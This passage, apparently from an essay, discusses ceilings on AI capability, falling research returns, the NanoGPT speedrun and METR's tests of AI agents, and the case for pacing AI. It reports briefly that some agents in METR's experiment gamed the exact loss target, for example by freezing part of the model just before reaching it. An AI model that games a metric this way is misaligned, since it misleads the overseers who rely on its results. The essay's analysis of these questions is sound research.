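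Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a stronger case for pessimism because its argument doesn't depend on benchmark scores. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems. But he argues that most human decisions concern people, markets, ecosystems and other things whose future is uncertain. Reliable information about them is limited, so additional reasoning improves decisions less and less. Heylighen cites Narayanan and Kapoor, who made the same argument about forecasting.

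Crime is one of his examples. Statistics may show roughly where and when crimes are most likely, but no system can predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has reliable data on what every potential offender is feeling and doing.

Heylighen also gives a reason why AI's recent progress may not continue. Language models learned from books and websites that condense what billions of people found out over thousands of years. Once a model has absorbed most of this knowledge, training on it again adds little. A model that rewrites its own software may become more efficient, but it doesn't learn anything new about the outside world by doing so. That requires observations and experiments, which he thinks people and machines will do best together.

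He is right that reasoning can't replace missing data, but better reasoning can reduce the amount of data a project needs. Suppose each drug trial takes five years, and researchers usually have to test four drugs, one after another, before finding one that works. Thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't shorten the trials. But if a better reasoner chose more promising drugs and needed only two trials, the search would take ten years instead of 20. It would still take at least five years, however intelligent the reasoner was.

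As with forecasting, the argument doesn't show how close people are to the limit. Heylighen relies on early results from two case studies as evidence that AI does worse than people on open-ended research. Those results cover only current systems, whose abilities could be far below the limit set by the available information.

### Where people stand on the scale

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks where people are on the scale that ends at AIXI. They might be so far down that they couldn't understand machines much more intelligent than themselves. Or they might already be near the top, and machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent but still understandable. People's behaviour often looks irrational until one knows what they want, so they may be better at achieving their goals than they seem. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but can't rule it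 out.

The answer also depends on how one measures intelligence. Hutter imagines a world that consists only of chess, where a program's intelligence I goes from 0 to 1 for perfect play. One could also measure it as

1 / (1 − I)

On this scale, programs with an I of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 score 10, 100 and 1,000, and a perfect player's score is infinite. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.99. But the 1/(1 − I) scale is more useful when errors have serious consequences. If I is the share of tasks a system completes, the score is the average number of tasks until its first failure.

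Ord gives a similar warning about METR's time horizon. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Another system might also be able to solve much harder problems.

A related dispute is about how much of the scale of intelligence lies between the least and the most capable people. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that very little does, because all human brains have nearly the same design. On his view, the difference between an average person and Einstein should be tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* explains that, if this is right, an AI that took ten years to get from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee might later get from an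 average person to Einstein in a day.

AI Impacts has collected evidence that the range of human performance is wide. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Programs also took a long time to cross the human range in several games. Go programs took about 25 years to cross most of it, and checkers programs took about 40 years to improve from the level of a respectable amateur to that of the world's best player.

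Both sides can cite Go. Go programs improved fairly gradually over 25 years. Then, in the six months to March 2016, they went from never having won an even game against a professional to beating one of the best players in the world.

Board games may be unusual, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Differences between people are also poor evidence about how hard it is to build a better mind. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so some people will be well below the human maximum no matter how hard it would be to raise that maximum. Similarly, a broken part makes a machine work badly no matter how hard the machine was to design.

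Slate Star Codex considers several ways to reconcile the two views. One starts, like Moravec's argument about robots, from the difference between old and new skills. A brain can guide a hand to a flying ball within milliseconds, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. If some people can use more of the brain's power for new tasks than others, the human range should be wide in chess and narrow in older skills. Alexander isn't satisfied with this explanation, because driving relies on old skills such as recognising objects and coordinating movements, yet self-driving cars at the time seemed to have been stuck for a while between the worst and the best human drivers.

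He finds another explanation more convincing, though surprising. People may be so far beyond other animals that there is room for large differences among people. On an invented scale, he gives a mouse 10 points, a chimpanzee 20, the least able person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. AI that gained points at a steady rate would then spend most of its time within the human range.

The dispute is partly about whether to compare abilities by subtraction or division. In an experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 attempts to learn to pick the odd object out of a group, children aged four to six needed 760, and the fastest people needed 138. The gap between the monkeys and the children is larger by subtraction, at 710 attempts to 622, but the gap between the children and the fastest people is much larger by division. The children needed 5.5 times as many attempts as the fastest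 people, while the monkeys needed only 1.9 times as many as the children.

In some tasks, the best people may be closer to the optimum than to the average person. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating is about 2,080 points above a beginner's, and most adults are probably closer to the beginner than to him. His peak rating is only about 1,100 points below the ceiling from Regan's argument. But if the ceiling from random play is right, Carlsen would be far closer to a beginner than to perfect play.

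In arithmetic, even the fastest people are far from the limit on speed. If an average person needs five minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers on paper and a champion can do it mentally in 30 seconds, the champion is ten times as fast. An ordinary computer is more than a billion times as fast as the champion.

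## From distance to priorities: where research effort pays

A task with a lot of headroom isn't necessarily a good one to work on, because progress on it may be very slow. What a researcher can achieve depends on two other quantities:

return = value of a point × points gained per unit of effort

Suppose AI is 5 points below the limit on task A, and a year of one researcher's work gains 2 points. On task B it is 80 points below the limit, but a year of work gains only 0.2 points. If a point is worth the same on both tasks, a year on A achieves ten times as much as a year on B, even though B has 16 times as much room to improve. B is the better choice only if a point on B is worth more than ten times as much as a point on A, which could be true if A is a puzzle test and B is the early diagnosis of a common cancer.

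Headroom limits how long a good rate can last. At 2 points a year, one researcher would use up A's headroom in two and a half years, while B's would last 400 years at 0.2 points a year. The rate on A would probably fall well before the last point, since the remaining errors tend to be the hardest to fix. Once it falls below B's rate, the researcher should switch to B, even if A still has a point or two left.

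### Estimating the rate from past work

The obvious way to estimate the rate is to plot results against total effort. The slope at the latest point is the current rate. The overall average slope usually overstates it, because it includes the easy gains at the start.

A curve is easier to extend if a change of scale makes it straight. METR (2026) describes two common patterns. In one, each doubling of total spending adds the same number of points. Suppose a doubling adds 5 points, and researchers have worked on the task for ten years, spending the same amount each year. At that rate, the next ten years add 5 points, or half a point a year, and the 20 years after that add another 5, or a quarter of a point a year. In the other, each doubling multiplies the result by the same factor. The usual measure is then the *elasticity*, the percentage by which the result grows when total spending grows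 by 1%.

Past records are much less useful for estimating the limit. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) studied how improvements shrink from one record to the next. If the nth record's improvement is proportional to n^β, the improvements add up to a finite total only when β is below −1. The paper found values around −1 for video-game speedruns, in which players try to finish a game as fast as possible, so the data couldn't show whether there was a limit. For machine-learning benchmarks, β was about −0.5, which gives no sign of a limit. But every game takes some minimum time to finish, and most benchmarks have some irreducible error, so the formula is safer for predicting the next few records than for finding a limit.

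### Why returns fall

The growth model that Ord discusses, which comes from the economist Charles Jones, includes two reasons for falling returns. The growth rate is proportional to L^λ / A^β, where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent β represents the *fishing-out effect*, in which people find the easiest ideas first, and λ represents the *stepping-on-toes effect*, in which researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 41%. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure such returns that uses Stockfish as an example, warns that accurate estimates can be hard to get even though the model is simple.

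*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested for falling returns by dividing growth rates by the number of researchers, a ratio called research productivity. By then, doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year for chips, by about 5% for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Most of that fall comes from a 23-fold increase in research effort, while growth slowed by less than half.

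The large increase for chips built up over more than 20 doublings, and each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring research productivity by exponential growth. Chips have become about 32 million times as dense, so it finds it unsurprising that the next doubling takes 25 times as many people as the first (its own round figure). By this count, each researcher now adds over a million times as much density as in 1970. Both descriptions are correct, and which one to use depends on how we value each gain. If every doubling is equally valuable, research has become less productive. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

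There are other disputes about the evidence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that some researchers blame flawed measurement and others think ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, though both explanations have critics. It counts at least five measures of research productivity, which don't move together. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the debate, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that growth can continue as long as research effort grows fast enough.

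Returns may also depend on how researchers divide their effort across ideas. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treated each noun that appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years as an idea, and counted it as dead after three years below that level. The number of active ideas grew after each big breakthrough and later fell, more steeply after the transformer than after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom. Of researchers' moves between subfields, 54% were into AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that when researchers crowd into the winning approach, they use up the variety of ideas that the next breakthrough needs.

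This is a plausible reason to keep some researchers on unfashionable methods, even where recent returns are low. The evidence for it is weaker, because nouns are a crude proxy for ideas, the sample includes only two or three breakthroughs, and the study doesn't show that crowding caused the decline.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Few fields record how many hours went into each advance, but the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, makes an estimate possible. Contributors try to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model on eight H100 chips to a loss of 3.28 nats per token on a set of web pages. They publish the code for each record, so anyone can see what changed.

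The first gains were large. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists nine steps in which contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 7.8, an average of 18% per step. By March 2026, the time was down to 1.43 minutes, after 77 records set by 36 contributors (METR, 2026).

In July, METR (2026) estimated how much work this had taken. It asked two prolific contributors about six of their records, and had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion. The language model's estimates for the six records were about 37% too low, so METR raised all its estimates to match. The total came to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour:

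| Period | Cost of labour | Training time | Cost of each 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about record 19 | about $50,000 | from 45 minutes to about 3 | about $200 |
| Later records, to April 2026 | about $200,000 | down by another 57% | about $2,500 |

The later rate is easy to reproduce. Cutting the time by 57% makes training 2.3 times as fast, which equals about 85 successive gains of 1%. Dividing $200,000 by 85 gives about $2,350 per gain, or 16 hours of work.

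The effort needed for a 1% gain rose more than twelvefold, but a switch from copying to inventing, rather than fishing-out, could explain most of the rise. The early records mostly applied techniques that other people had already published, and METR's total leaves out the hours those people spent. METR estimates that an original change takes about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as a copied one.

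After record 19, the effort needed for a 1% gain stayed roughly constant while training became twice as fast. In Jones's model, this means β is about zero, so there was no measurable fishing-out. The two contributors said good ideas were thinning out, but better tools and intuition had made up for it. METR doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range, and its estimates of people's time are very uncertain.

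The measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline. From May 2024 to March 2026, training in the contest became 31 times as fast, a factor of about 6.5 a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* starts from the original training of GPT-2, a similar model from 2019, and finds that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The contest's first version lacked many techniques already in use elsewhere, so some of the early speedup came from catching up.

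The value of these gains is even less certain than their cost. Nobody needs a faster way to train this model, so a record matters mainly if the method also works for larger ones. Muon, a method of adjusting the parameters during training that was invented early in the contest, later helped to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other tricks probably work only at one size. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* suggests that training could still become several orders of magnitude more efficient, particularly with larger design changes, but nobody has calculated a ceiling.

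### Agents and people on the same task

METR also gave six AI models the March 2026 version of the code and up to $10,000 each for computing. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their programs again. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

To compare agents with people, METR uses the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which both would achieve the same gain. It was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8. The agent achieves more than people would on a smaller budget, but falls behind on a larger one because it runs out of the kinds of improvement it can find. The best point to switch to people is before the horizon, when another dollar spent on the agent starts to yield less than a dollar spent on a person's time.

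The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. If a person needed only $1,000 for a 1% gain, the horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR's test set-up was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs.

Prime Intellect spent far more on a related contest to reduce the number of training steps. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours over two weeks. The record fell 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, each 1% reduction cost about $21,000. But the company used chips that would otherwise have been idle, so the real cost was probably much lower. For setting priorities, the relevant cost is the value of what the chips or people could have done instead.

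### When to measure the ceiling first

If the ceiling is very uncertain, measuring it can be more useful than trying to raise the score. Suppose a team has ten researcher-years to spend. On task C, models score 90%. There is a 50% chance that the ceiling is 100%, in which case the team would gain a point a year. Otherwise, errors in the answer key limit scores to 90%, and the team would gain nothing. On task D, the team would certainly gain 0.6 points a year.

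Without more information, the team should choose D, which yields 6 points, compared with an expected 5 on C. But suppose a researcher could find out in a year whether the ceiling is high or low by checking the answer key. The team would then have nine years left and gain 9 points on C if the ceiling is high, or 5.4 on D if it is low. The average is 7.2, which is 1.2 more than the team would get by choosing D without checking. The check would be worth doing if it took less than two and a half years.

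The team could also work on C for a year and see whether the score rises. A year without progress wouldn't prove that the ceiling is low, because the team might have tried the wrong methods.

Economists call the benefit of such a check the *value of information*. It is zero if no possible result would change the decision. If D yielded 2 points a year, the team should choose it whatever the ceiling on C is. Similarly, knowing whether perfect chess is rated 4,000 or 25,000 would change few people's plans. But estimates of the irreducible share of the best model's errors on the GoEmotions comments ranged from 39% to 100%, so it is worth finding out which is closer before spending years on that dataset.

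Knowing what limits performance on a task also helps researchers set priorities. In the contest to predict births, asking people whether they wanted a child improved predictions far more than adding government records did. A team that knew this beforehand would spend its money on interviews instead of larger models.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often have no record of effort and gains for the problems they compare. Many in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited money and time, use three factors instead. *Importance* is the value of solving the whole problem, *tractability* is the share of it that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and *neglectedness* is the percentage by which one more person or dollar would increase those resources.

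Multiplying the three gives the same return as before, because the size of the gap cancels out. B has 80 points left and A has 5, so solving B is worth 16 times as much as solving A if points are worth the same on both tasks. But one more researcher closes 40% of the gap on A in a year and only 0.25% of the gap on B, which is still a gain of 2 points on A and 0.2 points on B.

Neglectedness is therefore useful mainly when nobody has measured the slope, meaning how much one more researcher would add. If few people have worked on a problem, returns have probably fallen less, because fewer of the easy discoveries have been made and less work has been duplicated. But a problem can also be neglected because capable people tried it and gave up. Someone who knows the slope shouldn't count neglectedness again as a separate advantage.

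### Priorities for different kinds of work

A capability researcher can use the return formula directly. The main difficulty is deciding how much a one-point gain on a test matters, since it may not carry over to real work. It also makes sense to stop when little improvement is still possible, as the hardware limits showed for agents that write fast kernels.

A benchmark designer needs a test that will last. Its useful life is roughly the headroom divided by the points that the best models gain each year. If they gain 20 points a year, a test with 80 points left lasts about four years, and one with 5 points left lasts three months. A test on which models improve very slowly is no better, because random variation hides the gains. On a test of 400 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 20% by about two points, so a yearly gain of 0.2 points would be undetectable.

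Designers can also choose tasks on which a better score would be useful in itself. *Progress over Points* (2025) built such a test from the NanoGPT speedrun, using training time as the main measure. People still have to check how a system achieved its score. In METR's experiment, some of the agents' gains came from tricks that exploited the exact loss target, such as freezing part of the model just before reaching it. The contest's maintainer said he would reject such tricks.

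Safety evaluators and defenders may need to track AI's progress on tasks they don't want it to get better at. If a dangerous ability has a lot of headroom and is rising fast, it may become harmful before anyone has prepared for it. Suppose AI models succeed in 20% of simulated attacks on company networks, and the figure rises by 20 points a year. If evaluators consider 60% dangerous, defenders have two years to prepare, which is not enough if they need three years to replace the vulnerable systems.

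An attacker may also spend more than the evaluator did. METR warns that a score at one fixed budget isn't a satisfactory measure if results keep improving with spending. If a model succeeds in 10% of attacks with a budget of $100 and 20% with $1,000, it might succeed in 30% with $10,000. Evaluators should therefore report both the score and how fast it rises with spending.

### Whether to use these estimates to speed up AI

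The case for speeding up AI rests largely on its potential benefits to science and medicine. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI capable of accelerating research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years and greatly improve people's quality of life. Bloom and colleagues' results illustrate why more research effort is needed. If research productivity against cancer and heart disease falls by 5% a year, the number of researchers has to double every 14 years just to maintain the rate of progress. AI could supply much of that extra labour, although clinical trials would still take time.

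AI can also make neglected problems easier to study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes evidence that after the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on those with known structures. This is a good argument for aiming AI at particular scientific bottlenecks, but a weaker one for making AI more capable in general. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also cites economic models in which moderately capable AI draws scientists towards incremental work and only very capable AI leads them to explore.

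The case for pacing is strongest where AI speeds up AI research itself. Ord (August 2026) warns that this would probably accelerate what creates risks more than what reduces them, such as safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would leave less opportunity to learn from the harm done by weaker ones. A developer a few months ahead could gain a decisive lead, and a single AI with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. Ord lists possible restrictions, including limits on how much capability may rise each month and pauses at set levels, though he doesn't work out which would be best. In its paper, Forethought also expects faster progress to bring new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies along with the benefits.

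How urgent this is depends partly on the fishing-out effect. If doubling AI efficiency also doubles the amount of research AI can do, progress speeds up whenever λ is larger than β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which suggests that this condition holds. The estimate uses the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort, so it doesn't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would slow AI researchers down.

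Direct evidence of acceleration is mixed. METR reports that Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview estimated a roughly fourfold increase in its staff's productivity. METR also reports a survey in which four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. These are people's own estimates, and both Anthropic and METR advise caution about them. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, agents working alone contributed very little compared with people, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the experiment didn't test people and agents working together.

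One compromise is to advance protective capabilities first, such as finding and repairing software flaws or detecting dangerous behaviour in models. The return formula still applies, but the value of a point must subtract the harm it might enable. A gain that saves defenders $10 million but lets attackers do $15 million of damage has negative value, however little it cost to achieve. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether one wants to repair it or exploit it, so much depends on whether defenders get the better tools early enough to use them.

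Publishing the estimates could speed up capabilities, since a list of tasks with easy gains would show every developer where to work. But large companies can already measure returns in their experiments, so governments and defenders may learn more from published figures than they would. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report how long each round of improvement takes, which would make an acceleration easier to notice. METR's expenditure horizon could give a similar warning. If agents kept up with people at every budget, across all of AI research, the horizon would no longer exist, and AI research would count as automated under many companies' safety policies.
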